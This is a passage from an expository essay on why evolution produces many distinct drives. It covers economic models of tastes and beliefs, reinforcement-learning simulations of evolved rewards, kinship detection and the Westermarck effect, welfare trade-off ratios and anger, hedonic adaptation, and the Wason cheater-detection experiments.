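If the individual processes information flawlessly, then whenever it estimates a difference of, say, 0.1, the true difference averages 0.1. When such an individual is undecided between the outcomes themselves, neither choice is better on average, and the equation gives y = 0. It will still make mistakes because its signals are imperfect, but an inborn liking for food would not reduce them. It should want only descendants, because any other desire would make its choices worse. An individual that makes errors could also do best with y = 0 if the errors cancelled out at the point of indecision, but Samuelson and Swinkels show that this would be a coincidence, which almost any change in the environment would upset.

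One example shows how a taste can partly make up for a mistaken belief. The probability of success from accepting, p, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the individual observes it exactly. The probability of success from rejecting, q, is always one-third, but the individual sees a random number between 0 and 1 and treats it as the true value. On average, it believes that rejecting gives it a 50% chance, when the true figure is 33%. With no taste for accepting (y = 0), it accepts whenever p is higher than the random number, and it succeeds 50% of the time. With the best value of y, one-third, it succeeds about 52.5% of the time. If it had known the true value of q, it would have succeeded 55.6% of the time. The taste for accepting thus recovers a little under half of the success rate lost to bad information.

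Selection could instead have corrected the belief in this one example, since some ways of converting signals into estimates make y = 0 the best value. But Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the individual has to convert all its signals in the same way, and a method that suits one value of q is wrong for every other. They admit that no real animal is this limited, but argue that selection can adjust tastes much more easily than knowledge. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour those who eat the right amount, however complicated the path from carrots to healthy children. To produce the same behaviour through beliefs, it would have to build in an understanding of vitamin A and its effects on the body. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that the basic grammar of a language fits into a couple of dozen pages, while even today's rudimentary knowledge of nutrition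 would fill thousands.

### Why drives differ in strength

In the model, the strength of a drive depends on what the individual fails to understand, rather than on how important the drive's object is. Courtship matters a great deal for reproduction, but someone who already likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate taste for courting.

Only the errors an individual makes when it is undecided matter, and these can differ from its errors in general. Suppose that when it estimates that eating would add δ to its chance of success, the true gain averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. When it estimates a gain of 0.4, it is too optimistic, because the true gain averages 0.3. Yet the best value of y is 0.2, which makes it even keener to eat, because when it expects eating to lower its chance of success by 0.2, eating makes no difference on average. If its estimates are usually around 0.4, it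 will overestimate the benefit of eating on most occasions and still benefit from liking food more.

If the individual's judgement is less informative, the taste should be stronger. With a true difference of 0.1 + 0.1δ, the best value of y is 1, and the individual would refuse only if completely certain. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that blinking and coughing are like this. People can hold back for a few seconds, but the urge soon becomes irresistible, perhaps because our ancestors rarely had reliable evidence that they should not blink.

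Even an individual whose estimates are right on average can need a correction. In another of the examples, accepting succeeds with probability p and rejecting with probability q. Both average one-quarter, and so do the individual's estimates of them. The individual observes p exactly but has only a random signal of q, and that signal never exceeds one-half. It can therefore be undecided only when p is also below one-half. In those cases p averages about 0.18, which is less than the true value of q, so selection favours a mild dislike of accepting.

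Different tastes for the same object can also be useful in different settings. A hunter may be a fairly good judge of whether a hunting trip is too dangerous this week, but is probably a poor judge of whether it is safe to pass up a meal, because famine can follow many years of plenty. A strong taste for meat would send the hunter on reckless trips, while a weak one would lead the hunter to leave good meat uneaten. Samuelson and Swinkels propose a moderate taste for meat together with displeasure at leaving food in plain sight. If the taste is worth 0.1 and the displeasure 0.2, the hunter will go out only when the estimated cost to survival is below 0.1, but will eat meat already at hand unless the estimated cost is above 0.3.

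This would explain why cashews are hard to resist on the table and easy to leave in the pantry. It also implies that people would have been tempted against their better judgement in the ancestral environment too, so inner conflict is not simply a result of modern abundance. The explanation fits everyday experience, but the model shows only that selection could favour such a pattern. The explanation depends on a difference between how well foragers judge the risks of hunting and how well they judge the risks of going without food, and Samuelson and Swinkels did not measure either.

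### Learning from one's own offspring

The individual in this model has no time to learn. An individual that lived longer might start out wanting only offspring and learn from experience what produces them. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) explains why this would work poorly.

One paper compares natural selection to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The manager knows more about daily operations, so the owner does better to offer the right incentives than to dictate every decision. In the paper's foraging model, an animal chooses which foods to look for and where to look. Food supplies change too quickly for selection to fix both choices, so the animal that does best has an inborn liking for each food that matches the food's contribution to reproduction, and works out for itself where to find it. If each place always had the same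 food, selection could fix both choices and the animal would need no wants.

If the owner delegated even more, by giving the animal a desire for offspring and letting it find out which foods help, the animal could settle on the wrong foods. Robson and Robalino illustrate this with a small example. Option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, an average of 5/3. Option B produces one with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3, an average of 4/3. An individual that wants offspring but knows nothing about the options tries each of them once. It then commits to whichever produced more, or picks at random if they tied.

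Option A comes out ahead when it produces two and B produces one, which has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. B comes out ahead with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The remaining 4/9 are ties, and half of those lead to each option, so the individual commits to B with probability 1/9 + 2/9 = 1/3. An individual born with a preference for A never makes this mistake.

Individuals who experiment will average 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 14/9 offspring, or about 1.56, after making their choice. Those born preferring A average 1.67. The difference is only 7%, but over 20 generations it increases the ratio of the second type to the first nearly fourfold. A little more experience doesn't help much. After three trials of each option, an individual would still choose wrongly about 21% of the time, and few animals have enough offspring to use that many for testing.

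An inborn preference is an advantage over experimenting only if the environment is stable enough. Suppose A is the better option in some places and B in others, with the same numbers reversed. Someone born preferring A will average 5/3 offspring where A is better and 4/3 where B is better, while someone who experiments will average 14/9 in both. The inborn preference yields more offspring on average only if A is better in more than two-thirds of the places where its carriers grow up. Many facts about food and injury are much more reliable than that, but the best place to find berries changes from month to month, so selection would favor learning it.

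### How far inherited wants should override judgement

If ancestral experience and a person's own evidence are both useful, the best behaviour combines them. An earlier, preliminary paper, *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012), worked out how much weight an inherited want should have relative to a person's own judgement. Suppose, for example, that ancestral experience points to eating 100 grams of fat a day and a person's own evidence points to 50. Suppose also that fitness falls with the square of the distance from the right amount, which nobody knows exactly. If the ancestral information is four times as precise, it should get four-fifths of the weight, and the best choice is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 grams.

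A person who wanted only fitness, and knew nothing of the ancestral evidence, would eat 50. Rayo and Robson show that the following utility function leads the same person to the best choice:

U = F − (λ/(1 − λ))(a − n)²

Here F is fitness, a is the amount the person eats, n is the amount that ancestral experience favours, and λ is the share of the weight that should go to the ancestral information. With λ = 0.8, the multiplier is 4. The person sincerely believes that 50 grams is best but feels an aversion to straying from 100, and balancing the two leads them to eat 90 grams. They don't need to know where the aversion comes from. As λ approaches zero, the extra term vanishes and wanting fitness alone is best. As λ approaches 1, the extra term completely outweighs the desire for fitness.

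When a person faces several kinds of decision, each gets its own term and weight, which is a reason to expect many drives of different strengths. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Rivers are a greater danger in total than polar bears, because hikers must cross so many, but hikers worry more about the bears. People seldom have a good reason to approach a large carnivore, so an inherited fear can safely overrule judgement. They often have good reasons to cross a river, and whether they should depends on the water that day.

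A desire can also make up for knowledge that a person lacks. People are not born knowing that a child's health may depend on how compatible its parents' immune systems are. Rayo and Robson cite evidence that people like the smell of potential partners whose immune systems are compatible with their own. If that is right, someone can choose a suitable partner by smell without knowing that immune systems exist.

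These economic models partly support Symons, Tooby and Cosmides. They show that wanting fitness alone would usually be a poor design even if it were possible. This is a stronger reason to expect many drives than the claim that wanting fitness alone is impossible. But the models do not rule out a desire for offspring alongside the other drives. Rayo and Robson's formula includes one, and so does Samuelson and Swinkels' model, where success has a utility of its own. Rayo and Robson's formula does not prove that people have this desire, because, as they point out, it can be rewritten in terms of actions and circumstances, with no mention of offspring.

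Rayo and Robson also acknowledge that drives are only one solution. Individuals born with all the ancestral information could want fitness alone and choose equally well. Automatons that felt rewarded only for the best act in every possible situation could too. Both designs seem unrealistic for humans, since one requires detailed inborn knowledge and the other an immense list of responses. Selection also would not have replaced drives with either alternative if drives already led to the best choices. Rayo and Robson allow that humans may have ended up with drives by an accident of history.

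### Simulations of evolved rewards

Computer simulations let researchers see what selection produces when nobody decides in advance what the individuals should want. The simulations use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries various actions and repeats those that bring it a higher score, called the reward. A programmer usually writes the reward, but in these simulations it comes from evolution or a search through many candidate rewards.

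Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, put simple agents in an artificial world where they had to survive and reproduce. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. One rated how good the agent's current situation was, and stayed the same for life. The other chose the agent's actions, and learned to repeat those that had improved the rating. The programmers did not specify which situations were good, so an agent that inherited high ratings for dangerous situations would learn to seek them out. Only natural selection provided feedback on the ratings. Ackley and Littman found that populations with both evolution and learning were more likely to last to the end of the simulation than populations with only one. Inherited ratings that began at random had evolved to be good enough to learn from.

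Singh, Lewis and Barto turned the idea into a general method in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* and developed it further with Jonathan Sorg. The method separates fitness, a score the researchers calculate from an agent's whole life, from reward, which the agent learns from while it is alive. The researchers give each of a large set of possible reward functions to learning agents, let the agents live in a range of environments, and calculate their average fitness. The best reward function is the one whose agents have the highest average fitness, whatever it rewards.

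*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reports two experiments. In one, an agent lives in a small grid with two boxes that may contain food, and its fitness depends only on how much it eats. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first half of the agent's life. An agent that is rewarded only for eating learns nothing useful in that time, so it still has to discover how boxes work when food appears. The search over reward functions favoured those that also rewarded opening boxes. Agents with these rewards spent their early lives opening empty boxes, which would look like play to an observer, and ate more later because they already had the skill.

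Psychologists often distinguish intrinsic motivation, doing something for its own sake, from extrinsic motivation, doing it for an outside reward. Barto, Singh and Lewis argue in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that the simulations leave no sharp line between the two. A reward for eating and a reward for opening boxes work in the same way inside the agent. They differ only in degree, by how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to fitness. By this reasoning, curiosity can be explained in the same way as hunger, although it contributes to reproduction less directly.

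The simulations have an advantage over the economic models because their agents learn, so nobody has to assume what the agents believe. But in the box experiment, the researchers chose the environment, the measure of fitness and the list of possible rewards, so it cannot show which drives our ancestors needed. If that list includes fitness itself, the best reward can never do worse than fitness, so the informative result is that it did better. It did better because the agents had short lives, started out ignorant and received the feedback that mattered too late. If the boxes had contained food from the start and the agents had lived long enough, an agent rewarded only for eating would have had time to learn about boxes, and a separate liking for opening them would have helped much less.

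## How genes can build a drive into a brain

In the box experiment, the researchers could reward an agent for opening a box because their program defined what a box was. Genes influence how a brain grows, including its sensory receptors, many of its connections and the rules by which experience changes those connections. By contrast with the program, however, no gene contains a description of a particular person's sister, so each brain has to learn to recognise her by her face and voice. It also has to learn what respect looks like, since the signs of respect differ between societies. A drive to help a sister or to win respect therefore needs some link between what genes can specify in advance and what the brain learns later.

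### Internal regulatory variables

In *Internal Regulatory Variables and the Design of Human Motivation* (2008), Tooby, Cosmides and colleagues propose that the brain stores many quantities, called internal regulatory variables, whose only function is to regulate behaviour. For example, when carbon dioxide in the blood rises too quickly relative to oxygen, a person reading under the covers feels suffocated, loses interest in the book and moves until the feeling stops. Tooby and colleagues think social motives depend on similar quantities.

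The first example is foraging. What hunter-gatherers look for and pick up depends on at least four things: a food's calories per gram, its package size (the grams in each item caught or gathered), the time it takes to find, and its handling time, which includes catching, cracking, butchering and cooking. Models that include all four predict foragers' choices better than models that include only calories.

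One simple way to combine the four is to work out calories per hour. Suppose a 400-gram batch of nuts has 5 calories per gram and takes one hour to find and three to crack. The batch provides 2,000 calories in four hours, or 500 an hour. Antelope meat has only 1.5 calories per gram, but an animal with 20 kilograms of meat provides 30,000 calories. If it takes 38 hours to find and two to kill and butcher, the hunter gets 750 calories an hour. That hunter should walk past the nuts even after finding them, because cracking them would provide only 667 calories an hour.

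Tooby and colleagues infer that the brain stores these four values, or others correlated with them, for each of hundreds of foods. The models' success does not prove this, because foragers could make the same choices by following custom or a few rules of thumb.

A person's value, unlike the calories in a nut, depends on who is judging. A man whom many women find attractive is repulsive to his sister as a partner, yet she may be the person most willing to nurse him when he is ill. The brain would therefore have to store social variables separately for each acquaintance, and always in relation to itself.

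### The kinship index

Relatedness affects fitness in two ways. Helping relatives can spread a person's own genes, as Hamilton's rule describes, but inbreeding lowers the fitness of children conceived with them. Everyone carries some harmful gene variants that do damage only when a child inherits two copies. If a woman carries one, her brother has a one in two chance of carrying it too, and each carrier has a one in two chance of passing it to a child. A child of theirs would therefore have a 1/8 chance of inheriting two copies. Geneticists estimate that each person carries at least one to two "lethal equivalents", each a set of variants that together would prevent reproduction if doubled. With two of them, the expected loss of fitness is 2 × 1/8, or 25%. Tooby and colleagues cite a study of women who had children both by a brother or father and by an unrelated man. Of the children fathered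 by a relative, 54% died or had a severe mental disability or congenital disorder, compared with 8.7% of the others.

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that the brain keeps a kinship index for every familiar person, an estimate of how closely that person is related to oneself. A high index makes one more willing to help the person and disgusted by the thought of sex with them.

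A child cannot learn from experience which cues indicate kinship, because checking a cue would require already knowing who is kin. Lieberman and colleagues therefore looked for cues that would have been reliable among foragers. One, available only to older siblings, is seeing their own mother care for a newborn. The other is how many years two children live together while adults are looking after them. Forager bands often split up and rejoin, but children usually stay with their mothers, so siblings spend more time together than other children do. A child who used these cues would sometimes be wrong about who was kin, like the birds that feed whoever shares their nest.

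Lieberman and colleagues surveyed more than 600 people, most of them aged about 20. Some reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. Others judged how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked 19 offences, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister, by how wrong they considered them. The table gives the correlation between each response and the number of years the participant and sibling had lived together.

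| Response | Sample | Maternal cue absent | Maternal cue present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the sibling | 287 pairs | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 74 people | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Sexual disgust, ranked against other acts | 243 people | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Sexual disgust, rated by men | 246 pairs | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Years of living together mattered only for people without the maternal cue. People who had the cue were helpful however long they had lived with the sibling, averaging 8.5 on a scale that ran to 16, against 7.0 for the rest. Without it, helping and aversion took 14 to 18 years of living together to reach the same levels. The cue also predicted helping among older siblings alone. In 128 pairs, its correlation with helping was 0.32, and 0.22 when the researchers controlled for years together. The correlation between years together and helping fell from 0.24 to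 0.04 when they controlled for the cue.

The case for a single index depends on how the cues interact. When the first cue was present, the second had no influence on responses as different as donating a kidney and condemning strangers' incest. If each cue fed separately into helping and into disgust, both together should have had more effect than one. The brain therefore seems to combine the cues before they affect either motive. Conscious belief about who is related matters less, since years together predicted both helping and aversion even towards step-siblings and adoptive siblings, whom people knew to be unrelated.

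Long friendship could explain the helping but not the disgust, because friends are not usually disgusted by the thought of sex with each other. Only time with a sibling of the opposite sex affected people's moral views, which counts against the idea that a stable or traditional family encouraged both helping and disapproval of incest. If it had, years spent with a brother should have affected a man's views as much as years spent with a sister.

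The evidence is only correlational, and so few people gave moral judgements that the interaction between the cues was not statistically significant for those judgements. The researchers also inferred whether participants had seen their mother nursing a baby instead of asking them. They counted this cue as present if a participant had lived with the sibling since the sibling's birth and was certain they had the same mother.

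### Kibbutzim and Taiwanese minor marriages

In 1891 the anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that growing up together dulls sexual attraction, an idea now called the Westermarck effect. Unrelated children raised together are a better test of it than siblings, who also learn that incest is forbidden. Joseph Shepher studied such children on the kibbutzim, where growing up together does seem to have dulled attraction. Arthur Wolf studied "minor marriages" in Taiwan, in which a family took in a young girl and later married her to its son. According to Lieberman and colleagues, researchers found lower rates of marriage or fewer children within marriage in these settings, and more divorce and infidelity.

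These records measure desire only indirectly. Taiwanese couples whose parents paired them in childhood may have resented the arrangement or had less money than other couples, and either could have reduced births or ended marriages. Kibbutz members could have looked elsewhere for partners simply because newcomers were more interesting. The two cases are convincing mainly in combination, because Taiwanese parents pushed their children towards marriage while the kibbutzim left young people free to choose, and the results still agreed.

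Researchers also disagree about timing. Earlier work suggested that the aversion forms during a sensitive period in early childhood. Lieberman and colleagues found that the total years two children lived together predicted aversion better than the age at which they started. They suggest that the maternal cue, which is present only from a sibling's birth, may have created the impression of a sensitive period. That could apply to a Taiwanese boy who saw his mother care for his future wife as a baby, but it hardly fits the kibbutz, where the children raised together had different mothers.

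### Welfare trade-offs and anger

In the model, the kinship index affects helping through another variable, the welfare trade-off ratio (WTR). This is the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare relative to their own. It enters two rules, one for benefiting at another's expense and one for helping at one's own:

take the benefit if B(self) > WTR × C(other)

help if C(self) < WTR × B(other)

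B stands for benefit and C for cost. Someone with a ratio of 1/2 towards a flatmate will play loud music if they enjoy it more than half as much as the flatmate suffers from it. At a ratio of zero they ignore the flatmate's suffering, and at 1 they give it the same weight as their own enjoyment. If the ratio equals relatedness, the second rule becomes Hamilton's rule.

Tooby and colleagues expect kinship to set a minimum for the ratio. A person may raise it for a friend who returns favours or for a neighbour who could win a fight. They also expect people to have two ratios for each acquaintance, an intrinsic one for when nobody is watching and another, usually higher, for when the other person can see and respond.

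If other people's behaviour depends on such a ratio, a person benefits from being able to raise it, and Tooby and colleagues think anger evolved to do this. Their theory is part of a broader account of emotion. *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions* (Tooby and Cosmides, 2008) describes an emotion as a program that coordinates many others to deal with a situation that recurred in the ancestral environment. For example, when someone alone at night suspects that a predator is following them, their hearing sharpens, their hunger disappears and they start to see a cupboard as a hiding place.

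On this account, people get angry when someone's action reveals too low a ratio. Suppose Aaron ruins your scarf, which costs you 4 units of welfare, and you think a ratio of 1/2 is fair. If he used it to wipe ketchup off his face, a benefit of 1, his ratio towards you is at most 1/4, and you will be angry. If he used it as a tourniquet for his bleeding child, a benefit of 24, he could have done so with any ratio up to 6, so you have no reason to be angry.

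The theory also explains much of what angry people do. They ask whether Aaron knew whose scarf it was, insist that it was expensive and remind him of past favours, which could all change his estimate of what he owes them. They threaten to stop cooperating with a friend, or to hurt someone they do not cooperate with. A sincere apology calms them because it indicates that the ratio has gone up, even if the scarf cannot be repaired.

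In experiments by Aaron Sell and colleagues, people were less angry about the same loss when the person who caused it stood to gain a large sum of money rather than a small one. This supports the idea that people weigh their loss against the other person's gain. It is weaker evidence about the function of anger, because people who simply resent selfishness would respond the same way. Anger at a stranger who has already driven off is also hard to explain with the theory, unless it is a by-product of a response that evolved among people who would meet again.

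### What genes can reach

These models describe what the brain calculates, but not how genes could wire it to do so. Cosmides and Tooby (2013) expect the brain to be full of specialised systems, each with its own concepts, rules and regulatory variables. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that genes cannot directly specify most of what such systems would need.

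Turner uses the fear of death as an example. People learn the concept of death, and the neurons that come to represent it probably differ from one brain to the next, so genes cannot build a circuit that connects those neurons to fear. Turner thinks that, for the same reason, genes cannot build a circuit that responds to the thought of one's family or to the belief that another person has higher status. But they can build circuits that start from the senses. Cells in the retina develop in predictable places, so genes could connect them to a simple detector for cute faces that triggers a reward.

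Perhaps every brain learns to store a concept such as "person" in roughly the same place, where an innate circuit could find it. Turner objects that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently, yet blind people still care about others. Turner first estimated a less than 4% chance that genes have access to several such concepts, raised the estimate to 8% after talking with another researcher, and later cut it to 3%.

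Readers of the essay suggested two ways around the problem. First, genes can define goals using signals such as hunger, which come from systems that regulate the body. Animals had these systems long before they had brains that could learn complicated things. Second, genes can build a crude detector that picks out the right learned concept at the right time. For example, a gosling follows the first moving thing it meets. It has no innate picture of its mother, but it soon learns one, and the drive to follow attaches to that picture.

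A kinship index could work in the second way. Genes would only need to specify a rule that raises the index of any familiar person who meets certain conditions, without specifying "my sister". Living nearby for years is a fairly simple condition. Seeing one's own mother care for a newborn is harder to detect, because the child must first have learned who its mother is, and no one has yet identified a circuit that does this. Turner's argument makes a detailed innate concept of kinship unlikely, but it is compatible with rules that use learned concepts.

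### How innate rewards train learned values

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a more general proposal for how a few innate signals could produce many different wants. He divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which makes up over 90% of the brain, includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum and starts life without any knowledge. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of circuits that genes specify, and it produces the reward signals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the learning subsystem to an untrained artificial neural network, which could learn almost anything, and the steering subsystem to whatever determines what the network should learn.

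*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation* describes part of how genes can give rise to learned desires. The brain's learning subsystem contains circuits that learn to predict a signal a fraction of a second before it arrives. When a toddler eats a biscuit, taste receptors trigger an innate reward. After a few biscuits, these circuits respond to the sight of one, then to the tin, and eventually to the grandmother's kitchen where the tin is kept. Thirty years later the adult may love that kitchen for its own sake, though genes specified only the response to sugar and the rest was learned from experience.

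This division would also explain how so few genes can influence so many wants. Humans have about 25,000 genes and some 100 trillion connections between neurons. In the discussion of *The heritability of human values*, one contributor guesses that it would take thousands of lines of computer code to describe the innate reward circuits and millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes.

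Recent maps of the mouse brain fit this picture. Chen and Macosko (2026) report in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions have the greatest variety of neurons, although the cortex and cerebellum have far more cells. They argue that the learning regions grew by copying a few standard units, while each innate reaction needed its own cells. Much of that variety must serve reflexes such as swallowing, which requires dozens of muscles to be coordinated with breathing, so we can't count drives by counting types of neurons.

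Experiments on particular cells provide more direct evidence. Chen and Macosko cite studies in which stimulating specific groups of cells in rodents produced thirst, itch, nausea and feelings of social isolation. An animal may therefore have a need for company that works somewhat like hunger. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus is active when an animal is hungry, a neighbouring group is active when it is full, and each inhibits the other. In a few people, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus or midbrain has caused despair, shame or extreme generosity. These are isolated cases, but they suggest that the steering regions influence complex social feelings as well as bodily needs.

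### Approval as a reward

In *Social drives 2*, Byrnes applies the scheme to social life by proposing an innate "approval reward", which makes it pleasant when friends or people we admire seem to feel good about us, and unpleasant when they seem to feel bad. Such a reward would lead directly to people seeking credit, avoiding blame and wanting to be liked. Byrnes considers wanting to be liked a large part of status-seeking.

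Less obviously, finding approval rewarding also leads people to follow norms. Someone can earn the approval of people they admire by doing what those people value, whether that is being honest or wearing baggy jeans. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds rather than forty-year-olds because they care more about what the older teenagers think. Genes would need to specify only that approval is rewarding, and each culture would determine what earns it.

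Byrnes adds that imagining approval gives a weaker version of the same reward. People may do this thousands of times a day, often without noticing, and Byrnes identifies the resulting feeling as pride. Imagined approval would also influence which desires people regard as their own. Someone whose friends admire solitary walks and look down on reading will see walking as what they really want and reading as a bad habit. Among bookish friends, the same person would blame restlessness for keeping them from reading. Imagined approval could also make people considerate when nobody is watching, whereas Tooby and colleagues expect them to fall back on the lower, intrinsic ratio in that situation.

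One reader objected that approval cannot explain why people began punishing those who break norms, because punishing a liar wins approval only if onlookers already take it as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes replied that people first get angry at others for ordinary reasons, such as a sister wanting sushi when they want pizza. Once everyone has learned that anger at an act usually means disapproval of it, people can show anger to demonstrate what they value.

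The proposal accounts for a lot of behaviour with one reward, but there is little direct evidence for it. By analogy with the neurons for hunger and fullness, Byrnes suspects that separate groups of neurons mark other people as friends or enemies, though he acknowledges that nobody has found these groups.

### Why satisfaction fades

Even a drive for the right things needs a way to compare outcomes, and neurons compare them imprecisely. In an experiment that Robson and Robalino describe, two monkeys chose between gambles for juice and fixed amounts of it. The firing of their dopamine neurons after unexpected juice closely matched the values that the researchers had inferred from the monkeys' choices. If value is a physical signal of this kind, random variation in firing will hide small differences in value. Robson and Robalino compare the problem to choosing the range on a voltmeter, where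 the needle barely moves if the range is too high and sticks at the top if it is too low.

In their model, an individual chooses between two outcomes drawn at random from the same distribution, but perceives only which of several bands each one falls into. If they fall into different bands, it picks the better one. If they fall into the same band, it guesses, and is wrong half the time. With a single boundary that has a share F of all outcomes below it, the probability of a mistake is

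½F² + ½(1 − F)²

The probability of a mistake is smallest when F is one-half, so the boundary should be at the median. The individual then makes a mistake a quarter of the time. With N boundaries, each band should contain an equal share of the outcomes, and the probability of a mistake is 1/(2(N + 1)), or 5% with nine boundaries.

The best positions for the boundaries therefore depend on what life currently offers. Robson and Robalino simulate an individual with nine boundaries, which divide outcomes into ten bands. Outcomes are at first spread evenly between 0 and 1, then improve permanently, raising the average from 0.50 to 0.83. If the boundaries stayed where they were, 41% of outcomes would fall into the top band and mistakes would rise from 5% to nearly 14%. Instead, whenever an outcome lands in a band, the boundaries on either side move slightly closer together, so crowded bands shrink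 until each band again receives about a tenth of the outcomes. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2023), in *Adaptive utility*, show that a simple mechanism of this kind eventually minimises mistakes whatever the distribution of outcomes.

If satisfaction depends on how many boundaries an outcome exceeds, the improvement is pleasant only for a while. Outcomes exceed an average of 4.5 boundaries at first, 7.8 when life improves, and 4.5 again once the boundaries have moved. Psychologists call this pattern the hedonic treadmill. The individual ends up no happier than before the improvement, but can again tell a good outcome from a slightly better one.

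People often fail to foresee that their satisfaction will readjust to new circumstances. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and Los Angeles were about equally satisfied with their lives, although the Michigan students expected people in Los Angeles to be happier. Schkade and Kahneman considered this an error that could lead someone to move for no good reason. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue that the gap between expected and actual satisfaction may be part of a good design. The expected gain leads a person to choose the better place, and once they are there, a readjusted scale of satisfaction helps them choose well among the options available.

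The model also predicts that steady improvement stays pleasant, because the boundaries never fully catch up with it. Robson and Robalino suggest that this is one reason employees like wages that rise every year, even in jobs such as driving a bus, where long experience probably adds little to performance. They are more cautious about happiness than about choice, because there is better evidence that value signals guide decisions than that people feel those signals as pleasure. Adaptation also cannot be equally strong for every drive. A person who got used to suffocating would soon die, so some signals have to stay unpleasant for as long as the need lasts.

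## How to test whether a drive evolved for a purpose

Genes could build a liking for approval or a drive to help siblings, but this does not show that selection favoured either one for its effects. A widespread desire has four possible explanations. It may be an adaptation, a by-product of an adaptation, or something people learn from those around them. Or there may be no separate drive, and people seek the thing only as a means to something else, as drivers want petrol. These explanations can be combined, since people may inherit a drive and learn what satisfies it, but each leads to different predictions.

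| | Adaptation | By-product | Cultural learning | Means to another end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Reliable, often with little teaching | Follows the trait that causes it | Depends on what a child sees and practises | Begins when a person sees what the thing leads to |
| Spread across cultures | Nearly universal, though its objects may vary | Wherever the underlying trait meets the right trigger | Often patchy, with signs of contact between peoples | Wherever the thing is useful |
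| Other species | Likely where animals faced the same problem | Likely where animals share the underlying trait | Only where animals learn from each other | Only where animals can grasp or learn the connection |
| Cost | People will pay for it even if it brings nothing else | Usually low, or selection would have reduced it | Can be high if the group rewards it | People stop when it costs more than it brings |
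| Fit to an ancestral problem | Close, even in details | Loose or accidental | Close to local customs | Close to the person's present goals |

No single row is decisive. Sexual desire develops late even though nobody teaches it, and people in every society could independently invent a useful habit such as carrying water in containers. *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2015) points out that the alphabet began in one or a few places and spread by contact, while people exchange favours in every documented culture. That is good evidence that exchanging favours isn't a recent invention, but people everywhere might also have worked out that it is useful.

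The most informative test is usually whether a trait fits a problem that ancestors faced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* quotes a three-part version from Tooby and Cosmides. A trait is an adaptation if it has many features improbably well suited to such a problem, if chance is unlikely to have produced them, and if they are not better explained as by-products. The eye clearly passes, with its transparent cornea, adjustable iris and focusing lens. A trait is called adaptive if it raises fitness now, whether or not it is an adaptation, so counting the children of ambitious people would not show whether ambition is an adaptation.

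### The Wason task and cheater detection

Cosmides applied this standard to reasoning about exchange. In biologists' models, help between non-relatives lasts only if helpers can identify partners who take without repaying. If selection built a mechanism for detecting these cheats, people should be better at spotting them than at spotting other rule violations.

The test is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, G, 7 and 8. The rule is that a card with an A on one side has a 7 on the other, and the task is to choose only the cards that could prove the rule false. The answer is the A and the 8, because the 8 might have an A behind it. The 7 is irrelevant, since the rule allows any letter behind a 7. *Relevance theory explains the selection task* (Sperber, Cara and Girotto, 1995) reports that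 only about 10% of people get this right, and that most choose the A and the 7, or the A alone.

Familiar subject matter does little to help people check a descriptive rule. When the rule was that anyone with a certain disease will be forgetful, 26% of students correctly chose to check the patient with the disease and the patient who was not forgetful. When the rule was that teenagers who borrow the family car must fill the tank, 76% correctly chose the teenager who had borrowed the car and the one who had not bought petrol. Cosmides and Tooby report that usually 5% to 30% of people succeed with descriptive rules and 65% to 80% with rules of exchange. Taking a semester of logic does not improve performance on descriptive rules. People do as well with strange rules of exchange, such as a rule that only men with a tattooed face may eat cassava root, a prized food, as they do with familiar ones.

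To test whether an exchange simply makes people more logical, Cosmides reversed the order of some rules, as in "If you give me your watch, I'll give you $50." Someone looking for a cheat should check whoever took the money and whoever kept the watch. The logically correct cards are the other two, for the person who gave the watch and the person who got no money. With reversed rules, about 70% of people chose the cards that could expose a cheat rather than the logically correct ones.

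The psychologists Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn a general scheme for permissions, which they use whenever someone must meet a condition before acting. Cosmides and Tooby tested this with an imaginary law that adolescents must tie a piece of red volcanic rock round an ankle before going out at night. When they asked people to look for lawbreakers, 80% chose correctly, but only 44% did so when the law was about taking out the rubbish. Both laws are permissions, but only the first controls a benefit that someone could take without earning it. In another experiment, 68% succeeded when the suspect had a reason to cheat, but only 27% did when the suspect might have made an innocent mistake.

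People are also good at spotting breaches of safety rules, such as working with toxic gas without a mask, and they spot accidental breaches as readily as deliberate ones. This suggested that the brain might handle cheating and danger separately. In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient with bilateral limbic system damage*, Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) looked for evidence in a man known as R.M. A bicycle accident at age 25 had damaged regions at the front of his brain and cut off both amygdalae, structures involved in emotion, from much of their input.

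| | Safety rules correct | Exchange rules correct |
|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70% | 39% |
| 37 people without brain damage (average) | 71% | 70% |
| Patient R.B. | 85% | 83% |
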